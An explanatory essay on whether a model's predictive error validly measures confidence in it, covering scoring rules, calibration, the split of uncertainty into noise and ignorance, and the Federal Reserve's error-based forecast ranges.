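# Is Predictive Error a Valid Measure of Confidence in a Model?

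## What does it mean to define confidence by predictive error?

A predictive model is a procedure that uses information about a case to predict something its user does not yet know, such as tomorrow's weather, a patient's diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. Predictive error measures how far those predictions are from the actual outcomes. Meteorologists, statisticians and machine learning researchers compute it to compare models, but they disagree about how much it can establish. One view is that a model's error is the measure of how much confidence the model deserves, while another is that confidence is something else, which the error reflects only in part.

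"Uncertainty" can describe a forecast, a forecaster's state of mind or the weather itself. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), a paper on estimating what a model does not know, notes that the word has no generally accepted definition or agreed way to measure it. The argument therefore needs a few definitions first.

### Putting a number on a forecast

Many models return a predictive distribution, meaning a probability for each possible outcome of a case. For example, a weather model might give an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and a 20% chance of dry weather. A single day cannot prove the 80% right or wrong. A scoring rule addresses this by assigning a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, so that we can average the penalties over many days.

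Two scoring rules are in wide use. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for rain and 0 for no rain. Lower is better on both. For a forecaster who says 80%:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected, if the true chance of rain is 80% |
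|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The last column weights each penalty by how often it will occur: 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500, and 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The Brier score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of his day tempted forecasters to hedge, announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected to happen. (His formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above.)

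His remedy works because the score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80%, announcing 95% instead raises the expected log loss from 0.500 to 0.640 and the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825. Announcing 70% also raises them, to 0.526 and 0.17. For log loss, the general proof starts from the expected loss when the true chance is p and the forecast is q, which is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = p, and the curve bends upwards on both sides, so the expected loss is lowest there.

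Plausible penalties can lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for honestly reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%, and so would score better by overstating their confidence.

Predictive error is the average loss of a model's predictions on cases not used to build it. For example, one might fit a weather model to past years' records and then score its forecasts for every day of the following year. Chance affects the result. A forecaster who rightly says 80% on 100 separate days should average a Brier score of 0.16, with a standard error of 0.024.

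The choice of scoring rule also matters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For example, if the true chance of a flood is 2%, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better expected Brier score than one who always says 20% (0.02 against 0.052). But the first forecaster's expected log loss is infinite, because a flood can follow a forecast of zero, while the second's is 0.251. Researchers have not settled on one rule. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) reports both scores for its weather forecasts, while *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score to grade language models' forecasts of future events.

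Calibration, a separate test of the same forecasts, checks whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, those forecasts are calibrated. Brier ran an early check of this kind on 85 rain forecasts. It rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20% and after only half of those at 80% or above, so the forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but badly overstated the difference.

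A forecaster can pass the calibration test while knowing very little. Where rain falls on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score does distinguish such forecasts from more informative ones. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, a constant 30% scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and the forecasts actually issued score 0.19. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes the same trick for classifiers, in which attaching the model's overall accuracy to every answer reduces the calibration error to zero.

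The last two terms, noise and ignorance, are reasons a forecast may be uncertain. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation in the outcome that remains, given the inputs, even for someone who knows the true probabilities, as with the toss of a fair coin. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing the true probabilities, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50%, as for the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question. They also quote an example about a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give a best estimate of 20% but be unsure of it for lack of data. Some researchers doubt that noise and ignorance can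 be sharply separated, though each of these cases is clearly one or the other. Meteorologists call log loss the "ignorance score", but the name does not mean that it measures only ignorance in this sense.

### Stated uncertainty, error and scatter

Discussions of confidence often confuse three quantities. A model's stated uncertainty is the spread of its predictive distribution. Its predictive error depends on how its predictions compare with events. The scatter of the outcomes would be the same if nobody had built a model. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that much writing on machine learning fails to distinguish the three.

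In this example, three models forecast the noon temperature in three greenhouses. Each model gives a central value and a standard deviation. The figures on the right are the variance of the forecast, the mean squared difference between the central value and the actual temperature, and the variance of the actual temperatures, all in squared degrees.

| Forecast | Actual temperatures | Stated uncertainty | Predictive error | Scatter |
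|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°, give or take 10° | always 20° | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 30°, give or take 1° | always 20° | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 20°, give or take 1° | 10° or 30°, equally often | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The first model's forecast is needlessly vague for a steady greenhouse, and the second model's is confident but wrong for one. The third has the right average but misses the temperature swings entirely. Squared error depends only on the forecast's central value, whereas log loss, applied to the whole distribution, would also penalise the first model for its vagueness. The table omits one combination because it cannot last. If the temperature jumps between 10° and 30° and the inputs give no hint of which is coming, no forecast can keep its mean squared error below 100.

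In the rain forecast, stated uncertainty, expected error and scatter also differ when measured on the same scale. Bickford Smith and colleagues measure stated uncertainty as the expected loss if the model's own probabilities were true. For a forecast of 80%, that is a Brier score of 0.16. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the forecast's expected score is 0.34. The scatter is 0.25, the expected score of someone who knows the true chance. The forecast's stated uncertainty is therefore lower than both its expected error and the scatter.

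A gap of this kind is hard to detect from the model's output alone. Cho notes in *How to think of uncertainty and calibration … (2)* that the distribution a model computes reflects at most the uncertainty that particular model can capture. If the designers had drawn a different training sample, or started the learning algorithm from different random numbers, they would have obtained a different model with different probabilities, and a single model's output need not show any of that variation.

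### Two versions of the claim

"Confidence is predictive error" can mean two things. One is that confidence in a single prediction is the probability that the prediction is correct, which Mucsányi and colleagues adopt as their working definition. If diagnostic software labels a scan "healthy" with confidence 0.97, that confidence is accurate when the label has a 97% chance of being right.

The other version defines confidence in the model as a whole by its measured error on new cases. If the software mislabels 40 out of 1,000 new scans, its error rate is 4%, and on this view a hospital should base its confidence on that figure. A similar idea in philosophy is reliabilism, the theory that a belief is warranted if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly take this attitude to machine learning, which would explain why they adopt models whose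 workings they cannot inspect.

The two versions are closely related mathematically. Lahlou and colleagues write R(f, x) for the expected loss of a predictor f at one input x, and R(f) for the average of R(f, x) over all the inputs the predictor will receive. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f, x) is one minus the probability of being correct, the subject of the first version, and R(f) is the overall error rate, the subject of the second. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) even call the expected loss at an input its "total uncertainty".

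Averaging still matters in practice, because an overall error rate of 4% could come from a rate of 1% for half of the patients and 7% for the other half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case, and she cannot learn that from the average.

R(f) is, however, much easier to measure than R(f, x). The mean loss on a few thousand fresh cases gives a good estimate of R(f). Estimating R(f, x) the same way would require many outcomes for the same input, and most inputs appear only once, with one outcome. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore treat the truthfulness of confidence in each individual case as impossible to measure and use calibration instead, which is necessary for truthful confidence but not sufficient. A few datasets avoid this problem by providing many labels for each input. In CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs, between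 47 and 63 people labelled each image, and Paplhám and colleagues use the spread of such labels to approximate the true probabilities.

### What a valid definition would have to do

If confidence in a model is defined by its predictive error, a high error should mean little trust. For the definition to be valid, the error would have to be high when trust is misplaced and low when it is deserved. It would also have to be possible to check the error against events.

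A table of losses in Mucsányi and colleagues' textbook shows why the first two conditions matter. Telling a sick patient that he is healthy carries a loss of 10, telling a healthy patient that he is sick carries a loss of 1, and referring the case to a human doctor carries a loss of 0.5. Answering "healthy" therefore has a lower expected loss than a referral only when the chance of disease is below 5%. If software is 97% confident that a patient is healthy, the implied expected loss is 0.3, so the hospital accepts the answer. But if one in ten such patients is sick, the expected loss is 1.0, twice that of a referral, and a valid measure would have led the hospital to refer them. Underconfidence also increases the loss. When the 97% is accurate, a measure that leads the hospital to refer every such patient raises the expected loss from 0.3 to 0.5 per patient.

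A measure of confidence has to work where people use the model, which may differ from where they tested it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe at the start of *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models that are very accurate under training conditions can fail badly in real-world settings.

Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's stated uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that some comparison with an outside source of truth is essential. Predictive error provides a comparison that can be checked, since computing it takes only a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes. It is less obvious what counts as a low error. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the lowest score any forecaster could reach depends on the amount of noise in the outcomes, which is usually unknown.

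One view is that predictive error is the true measure of confidence in a model, because every flaw in the model and every source of chance contributes to its errors. The opposing view is that predictive error mixes noise in the world with gaps in what the model has learned, so it cannot show whether the model can detect those gaps.

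## Why might predictive error capture every source of uncertainty?

A weather model can go wrong in many ways. Its designers may have had too few years of records, left out the effect of a nearby lake, used readings from a faulty thermometer or made a mistake in the code. Even a faultless model would sometimes be wrong, because the weather is partly random. The argument for predictive error is that these problems matter to someone who relies on the forecasts only if they widen the gap between forecast and outcome. Predictive error measures that gap, so every problem that matters to the user should increase it.

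### How separate faults add up

For squared error, statisticians can write the sum exactly. Suppose the noon temperature is 18° or 22°, equally often, on days with the same inputs. The best possible forecast is the mean, 20°, and even that has a mean squared error of 4, which is the noise.

Now suppose that a team fits a model with a slightly wrong structure to one sample of past records. Half of the samples the team might have drawn lead to a forecast of 20.3° and the other half to 21.7°. The average of these forecasts is 21°, which is 1° too high. This systematic miss is the bias, and its square is 1. The forecasts also vary around their own average by 0.7° in either direction, which gives a variance of 0.49, or about 0.5. The expected squared error is then:

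noise + squared bias + variance = 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5

Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result. The four equally likely pairs of forecast and outcome have squared errors of 5.29, 2.89, 13.69 and 0.09, and their mean is 5.49.

For the general proof, let y be the outcome, m its true mean given the inputs, g the fitted model's forecast and ḡ the average of g over all the samples the team might have drawn. Then y − g = (y − m) + (m − ḡ) + (ḡ − g). Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The squares average to the noise, the squared bias and the variance. The cross products average to zero because y − m and ḡ − g each average to zero, m − ḡ is a constant, and the noise on a new day is independent of which sample the team drew.

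Different changes to the model affect different parts of the sum:

| | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Four times as much data | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 5.125 |
| A coding mistake adds 2° to every forecast | 4 | 9 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| A new input accounts for half of the noise | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

(The second row assumes that variance shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, as it does for simple averages, and the last assumes that the new input leaves bias and variance alone.)

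The coding mistake more than doubles the error but doesn't change the variance. A common way to estimate a model's ignorance is to train an ensemble, a set of models fitted to different samples or from different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions disagree. In this example the disagreement is 0.5 with or without the coding mistake, because every member of the ensemble contains it. Disagreement also omits the original bias of 1, which comes from the structure that all the members share, whereas the error includes both the bias and the effect of the mistake. Experiments have found that disagreement in real ensembles also omits bias from shared structure.

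In practice the team has only one fitted model. If its sample produced the forecast of 21.7°, the model's expected squared error is 4 + 1.7² = 6.89. If it produced 20.3°, the expected squared error is only 4.09. Testing the model on new days estimates whichever figure applies, so the estimate also includes error from the particular sample the team drew.

Faults can also cancel each other. A coding mistake that subtracted 1° from every forecast would remove the bias and lower the error from 5.5 to 4.5. Someone who measures trust by predictive error has to accept that the mistake makes the model more trustworthy. That is reasonable for a person who only uses the forecasts, but only as long as the mistake stays in the code.

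Social scientists worry about more sources of error. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) divides the gap between a prediction and the true outcome into chance, a model whose form differs from the true relationship, badly measured outcomes in the training data, and badly measured or missing inputs. Suppose a pupil scores 70 in an exam. A perfect model with perfect information would have predicted 66. A real model trained on perfect data would have predicted 63, and the same model trained on carelessly marked past exams would have predicted 62. Given the pupil's incomplete record, that model predicts 58. Of the 12-mark error, 4 marks come from chance, 3 from the form of the model, 1 from the careless marking and 4 from the incomplete record.

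The school can observe only the 58 and the 70. Yan and Rahal argue that researchers can never know whether they have eliminated all the reducible error, so they can never say how predictable an outcome is. An advocate of predictive error can reply that the school can still calculate the total error of 12 without knowing how much of it is reducible.

A similar rule applies to probability forecasts. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) treats a model's expected loss at an input as a natural measure of its total uncertainty there. The paper splits this loss into the noise floor, which is the expected loss of a perfect forecaster with the same inputs, and the excess loss, which depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In the earlier example, where the model forecasts an 80% chance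 of rain and the true chance is 50%, the expected Brier score of 0.34 is the sum of a noise floor of 0.25 and an excess loss of 0.3² = 0.09.

They also point out that the total is linear in the true probabilities, which makes it much easier to estimate than its parts. Averaging the forecast's penalties over many such days gives about 0.34, even if nobody knows that the chance of rain was 50%. Splitting the 0.34 into 0.25 and 0.09 requires knowing that chance.

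### Why the source may not matter to a decision

Knowing how the error divides is of little use unless it changes what someone does, and when there is only one decision to make, it doesn't. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert can hire a cover for €200, and rain on an uncovered stage would cost €1,000. In one town, long records show that the chance of rain is 30%. In another, the organiser has two forecasts, of 10% and 50%, and considers each equally likely to be right.

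Without the cover, the expected loss in the first town is 0.3 × €1,000 = €300. In the second town it is 0.5 × €100 + 0.5 × €500, which is also €300. The organiser should hire the cover in both towns, even though the uncertainty is all noise in the first and partly ignorance in the second.

The general reason is that an expected loss is the sum of the losses in each outcome, weighted by the outcomes' overall probabilities. Someone unsure which of several hypotheses is right can average the probabilities over the hypotheses and then compute the expected loss, or compute the expected loss under each hypothesis and average those. Both methods give the same answer, so two situations with the same overall probabilities call for the same action.

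In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues base their definition of uncertainty on this principle, drawing on a decision theory tradition that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Their measure is the loss a person should expect from the best available action if the person's beliefs are true. For the concert organiser, it is €200 in both towns. For someone who must name a single number and is penalised by the squared error, it is the variance. For someone who reports probabilities and is scored by log loss, it is the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. People facing different decisions should therefore use different measures of uncertainty, but none of these measures depends on where the probabilities came from.

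The argument applies to a single decision with fixed probabilities. It doesn't apply if the organiser can pay for a better forecast before deciding, because research might show which forecast is right in the second town but could not improve on the 30% in the first.

### Checking a model from outside

The organiser's calculation uses their own probabilities, which may be wrong, so *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* keeps stated uncertainty separate from predictive error. Someone who equates confidence with error can cite the same point in support of their view, because it means a model's stated uncertainty is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

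Suppose a thermometer always reads 1° too high, and a researcher averages 10,000 of its readings to estimate the average temperature of a room. If the readings have a standard deviation of 2°, the usual formula gives the estimate a standard error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02°. The formula is valid only if errors in the readings are independent and average to zero. Here they average 1°, so the estimate is off by about fifty times its standard error. A million readings would shrink the standard error to 0.002° but leave the 1° error. The researcher could detect this error by comparing the thermometer with an accurate one, but not from the readings alone.

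However, the predictions have to be compared with something independent of the fault. If a researcher trains a model on readings from the bad thermometer and then tests it against more readings from it, the measured error will not include the 1°. Yan and Rahal avoid this problem in theory by defining error against the true outcome, but a researcher can only compute error against the recorded outcome. The claim that every flaw shows up in the errors is therefore safer when error is defined against the true outcome than when it is defined against the recorded one.

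### Judging forecasters by their forecasts

Some statisticians have held for decades that statistics should be about predicting things people can observe, a position known as predictivism. Its best-known philosophical defender was the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In *Theory of Probability*, published in English in 1974, he denied that probabilities exist in the outside world. He defined a probability as one person's degree of belief about an event that observation could settle.

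De Finetti defined such a probability in two ways, one using bets and the other using a squared penalty like the Brier score. The penalty can reflect faulty reasoning as well as bad luck. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 50%, which add up to more than 100%. If we square the gap between each probability and the outcome and add the results, the penalty is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Probabilities of 60% and 40% would have a lower penalty in both cases, 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it stays dry. De Finetti proved that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, some consistent set has a lower penalty whatever happens.

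The American statistician Seymour Geisser brought the emphasis on observable events into everyday statistical practice. In *Predictive Inference* (1993), he objected to his colleagues' preoccupation with parameters, such as the slope of a line through a set of points. A parameter often exists only inside a model that nobody believes is exactly true, so no observation can show whether an estimate of it was right. A prediction of the next point can be checked once that point is observed. In the 1970s Geisser had also helped develop cross-validation, in which a statistician sets aside some of the data, predicts it from the rest and scores the predictions.

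The British statistician Philip Dawid turned the position into a rule for assessing forecasters. His 1984 paper *Statistical Theory: The Prequential Approach* describes a forecaster who gives probabilities for the next outcome, sees what happens, and then forecasts the one after that. ("Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential".) According to his prequential principle, an assessment of the forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. It should not depend on the theory behind the forecasts or on what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.

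Suppose two weather services both forecast an 80%, 30% and 60% chance of rain for three days, and it rains on the first and third. Each service's Brier scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which average about 0.10. One service simulates the atmosphere, while the other copies its figures from a newspaper. By Dawid's principle, they have done equally well. Many people would still trust the simulation more for tomorrow's forecast, because the newspaper might not be published. The principle allows this because it applies only to past forecasts. Trusting the next one requires a further assumption that the future will resemble the record.

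A prequential score also has a technical advantage over the decomposition into noise, bias and variance, because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. The decomposition refers to the true mean of the outcomes, which nobody can observe and which de Finetti would not have accepted as a real quantity.

### How the Federal Reserve uses its past errors

The US Federal Reserve measures uncertainty in a similar way. Four times a year, the members of its rate-setting committee publish projections for the economy. The Fed draws ranges around the median projections, basing their width on the size of past forecasting errors. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*.

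The Federal Reserve collects old forecasts from six sources: the committee, the Fed's own staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the presidential administration and two surveys of private forecasters. It uses forecasts published at the same time of year as the new projections, compares them with what happened over the past 20 years, and computes the root mean squared error. Reifschneider and Tulip found that the forecasters differed little in accuracy, so the whole group's errors can stand in for those the committee is likely to make.

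The table in the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in July with the committee's June projections, uses forecasts for the years 2006 to 2025. It gives these average errors, in percentage points:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | ±0.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | ±1.0 | ±1.6 | ±1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | ±0.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.3 |

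If future errors resemble past ones and are spread evenly on both sides of the projections, outcomes should fall within these ranges about 70% of the time. The median projection for unemployment at the end of 2028 was 4.2%, so the range runs from 2.3% to 6.1%.

The policymakers' own projections for that date ranged only from 4.0% to 4.4%. The Federal Reserve notes that its policymakers' projections differ from one another by much less than forecasters' typical past errors. This is because, much as with ensembles, forecasters who share the same data and much the same understanding of the economy will agree about many things that turn out to be wrong, and none of them can foresee a pandemic. Anyone who took their agreement as a measure of certainty would expect far more accuracy than forecasters have achieved.

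Twenty years is a short record, though. Even if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a root mean squared error based on 20 of them would have a standard error of about 16% of its value. That may be why the inflation range is narrower for 2028 than for 2027, even though one would expect the more distant year to be harder to predict.

Reifschneider and Tulip compare this method with two others. A central bank can run a model of the economy many times with random shocks and see how much the results vary, as Norway's does, but the answer then depends on the model being right. Economists also build such models with hindsight, which tends to understate the uncertainty, although the models leave out information that forecasters had at the time, which tends to overstate it. In some cases the simulated ranges are close to those based on past errors. Forecasters can also state their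 own ranges, but psychologists have found that people's ranges are regularly too narrow, even when the people are experts or have been warned about overconfidence. Past errors come from forecasts that people made under real conditions, without knowing the outcome.

Even so, the Federal Reserve supplements the errors by asking each policymaker whether the uncertainty around their projections is higher than, lower than or broadly similar to its level over the past 20 years. Reifschneider and Tulip explain that the economy may have become more or less predictable, and that policymakers may know of something in current conditions that a 20-year average would not reflect. In well over half of the sets of projections between late 2007 and the time of their paper, most policymakers judged the outlook to be more uncertain than normal.

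By asking this question, the Federal Reserve concedes that someone may have good reason to trust a forecast less before any new errors appear. A defender of predictive error can respond that uncertainty today is the error to expect today, and that the historical average is only an estimate of it. An answer of "higher" is then a prediction, which later errors can test. Economists have tried a similar test on the Bank of England's published judgements about whether the risks to its forecasts lie mostly on one side, and the results cast doubt on how accurate those judgements were. But policymakers have to answer before the new errors arrive, so they need to know something about the economy, and about the weaknesses of their own forecasts, that the historical average leaves out.

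## How does predictive error mix noise with ignorance?

The Federal Reserve's average error for unemployment in 2028 is 1.9 percentage points. That figure doesn't show whether better economists could have halved the error or whether nobody could have done much better. The main argument against using predictive error as a measure of confidence is that it cannot by itself separate the economy's unpredictability from the forecasters' ignorance, and only the ignorance is their shortcoming.

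### A sum with two unknown parts

The argument rests on the split of expected loss into a noise floor and an excess loss, which is possible for every proper scoring rule. Write L(q, p) for the expected loss of a forecast q when the true probability is p. The noise floor is then L(p, p), and adding and subtracting it gives:

L(q, p) = L(p, p) + [L(q, p) − L(p, p)]

expected loss = noise floor + excess loss

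The algebra would work for any penalty at all, but under a proper scoring rule the excess loss is never negative. For log loss and the Brier score it is zero only when q equals p. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, call the two parts entropy and divergence. When there are two possible outcomes, they are:

| | Noise floor | Excess loss |
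|---|---|---|
| Brier score | p(1 − p) | (q − p)² |
| Log loss | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] |

Both parts depend on p, which a test record doesn't contain, so the record gives an estimate only of their sum.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a model with the best possible probabilities and a model with poor ones could both have a Brier score of 0.15. Suppose one forecaster gives 18.4% to events that have an 18.4% chance of happening. The noise floor is 0.184 × 0.816 = 0.15, and the excess loss is zero. Another forecaster gives 61.3% to events that are certain to happen, so the noise floor is zero and the excess loss is 0.387² = 0.15.

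### Two reasons for saying 50%

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. For a large group of scans, the model predicts a 50% chance. The scans may be ambiguous, each with a true 50% chance of leading to a cast. Or they may be clear-cut, with half the bones certainly needing a cast and half certainly not, but the model cannot distinguish between them.

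| | Ambiguous scans | Clear-cut scans |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share that need a cast | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected log loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Noise floor | 0.693 | 0 |
| Excess loss | 0 | 0.693 |

If a model gives every scan a probability of 0.5, its log loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 on each one, whether or not the patient needs a cast. The Brier score is also constant, at 0.25, so changing the scoring rule doesn't help separate noise from ignorance. If the scans are ambiguous, no model could predict better from them, and a hospital would waste its money paying for a replacement. If they are clear-cut, a competent radiologist would read them all correctly, while the model does no better than a coin flip.

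Intermediate cases have the same total. If half of the scans have a 90% chance of leading to a cast and the other half have a 10% chance, the noise floor is 0.325 and the excess loss is 0.368, which add up to 0.693.

Noise can also make predictive error rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Suppose a meteorologist works in a town where the true chance of rain on certain days is 40%, and forecasts exactly that. The expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, all of it noise. A novice in a desert, where the chance of rain is 2%, forecasts 15% every day. The novice's expected score is 0.0196 for noise plus 0.13² = 0.0169 for ignorance, or about 0.037. Lower scores are better, so the novice scores over six times better than the meteorologist despite overstating the chance of rain more than sevenfold.

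A low error may only mean that the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that being right every time about whether the sun will rise tomorrow is not impressive.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger test gives a more precise estimate of the total error, but it doesn't show how much of that error is noise and how much is ignorance. Suppose the hospital records the outcomes of ten scans that the model cannot tell apart. If the scans are ambiguous, each outcome is random, with even odds. If they are clear-cut, nothing about an individual patient is random, but the next patient is equally likely to be of either kind. Either way, any particular sequence of ten outcomes has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

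Even with a million scans, every possible record of outcomes is exactly as likely in one situation as in the other, so no statistical test on the outcomes can tell the two apart. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the same point with coins. A calibrated predictor may give a probability of 50% because it has identified a coin as fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. A second independent label for each scan, such as another doctor's opinion, would make it possible to tell the situations apart, but many datasets have only one.

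The scans differ, and a better model might find a feature that separates them. Its lower error would prove that some of the old model's error came from ignorance. But if nobody finds such a feature, the scans may be ambiguous, or the feature may be one that nobody has tried. Ruling out ignorance with only one label per scan therefore requires further assumptions, even though such labels can reveal it.

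Suppose a statistician wants to use labelled past cases to calculate an interval for the true probability of an outcome in a new case. The interval should contain that probability at least 90% of the time, averaged over new cases, whatever process generated the data. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that if no input ever occurs twice, such intervals have a minimum average length that doesn't depend on the amount of data. If the true probability is 50% in every case, the minimum is 0.9, almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

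The figure of 0.9 arises because the data would look the same in two different situations. In one, every scan has a true probability of 50%. In the other, the true probabilities are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, with no pattern linking them to the scans. To work in the second situation, the method must produce an interval with a 90% chance of containing a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the interval must cover 90% of the range on average. Because the method cannot distinguish the two situations, its intervals are just as long when every true probability is 50%.

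The limit is less severe when outcomes are nearly certain. If every case has a true probability of 5%, Barber's formula gives a minimum interval length of 0.25, and at 1% the minimum is 0.05. She constructed a method whose intervals approach the minimum length when there is enough data to estimate the true probabilities well, so the limit is not an artefact of the proof.

Her result doesn't apply to predictions of the outcomes themselves. Statisticians can guarantee, without assumptions about the process, that a set of possible labels will contain the right one 90% of the time. An advocate of predictive error could reasonably count this in its favour, since ignorance can't be given such a guarantee. But for an ambiguous scan the set will usually be "cast or no cast", which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide, and the model might produce the same set for a clear-cut scan that it hasn't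 learned to classify.

A statistician can shorten the intervals by assuming that scans that look alike have similar chances of leading to a cast. Similar scans can then be treated as repeats of the same case, and the interval narrows as data accumulate. This is often reasonable, but the interval is then only as trustworthy as the assumption. Johnson and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data in which the true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Even with a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a method that assumes a certain degree of smoothness) both gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where their probabilities were wrong.

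### What calibration hides

The table of X-ray scans shows a calibration error of zero in both situations, so calibration cannot separate them either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain why by splitting the excess loss again:

excess loss = calibration loss + grouping loss

An ordinary calibration test detects calibration loss but not grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. Under the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among those cases.

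They give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people. Some of them might be certain to have cancer while the others have a 20% risk. If the two subgroups are equally large, the average risk is 60%, which matches the forecast, so the calibration loss is zero. The expected Brier score is 0.24. The noise floor is 0.08, the average of 0 for the first subgroup and 0.16 for the second. The remaining 0.16 is grouping loss, the square of the 0.4 gap between each person's true risk and the forecast. For the clear-cut X-rays, the entire excess loss is grouping loss.

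Accuracy can also fail to reveal a model's ignorance. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability of "yes" to a group of cases whose true probabilities range from 55% to 85%. "Yes" is the best answer for all of them, so no other model could be more accurate, even though the model's probability is wrong in nearly every case.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues devised a way to detect some of this loss. They group cases with similar forecasts and use part of the data to find a feature that divides each group into regions with different outcome frequencies. They measure those frequencies on the rest of the data to avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a real one. If cases with a forecast of 70% divide into two equal regions with frequencies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be larger, because the true probabilities can also vary within each region.

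They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 pictures that depicted the same sorts of objects in the form of paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. Calibrating their probabilities did not remove it. One calibrated classifier was strongly overconfident about some kinds of picture and underconfident about others, and these errors cancelled out on average. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss on topics missing from its final stage of training.

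On ordinary ImageNet photographs and familiar topics, the researchers found little or no grouping loss. This is weaker evidence than the positive results, because the method gives only a lower bound. The researchers acknowledge that identifying a model without grouping loss would also require an upper bound, which Johnson and colleagues note is difficult to obtain.

### Measuring ignorance by excess loss

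A defender of predictive error can accept this and define ignorance as only the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond what noise causes. Lahlou and colleagues propose a method for estimating it, called DEUP, which trains a second model to predict the first model's loss at each input, using cases that the first model did not train on. DEUP then subtracts an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss.

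In the earlier temperature example, the model that forecast 21.7° had an expected squared error of 6.89, of which 4 was noise. With enough data, the second model would learn to predict this error, and subtracting the noise would leave 2.89. Unlike the disagreement within an ensemble, the 2.89 includes error from the first model's structure.

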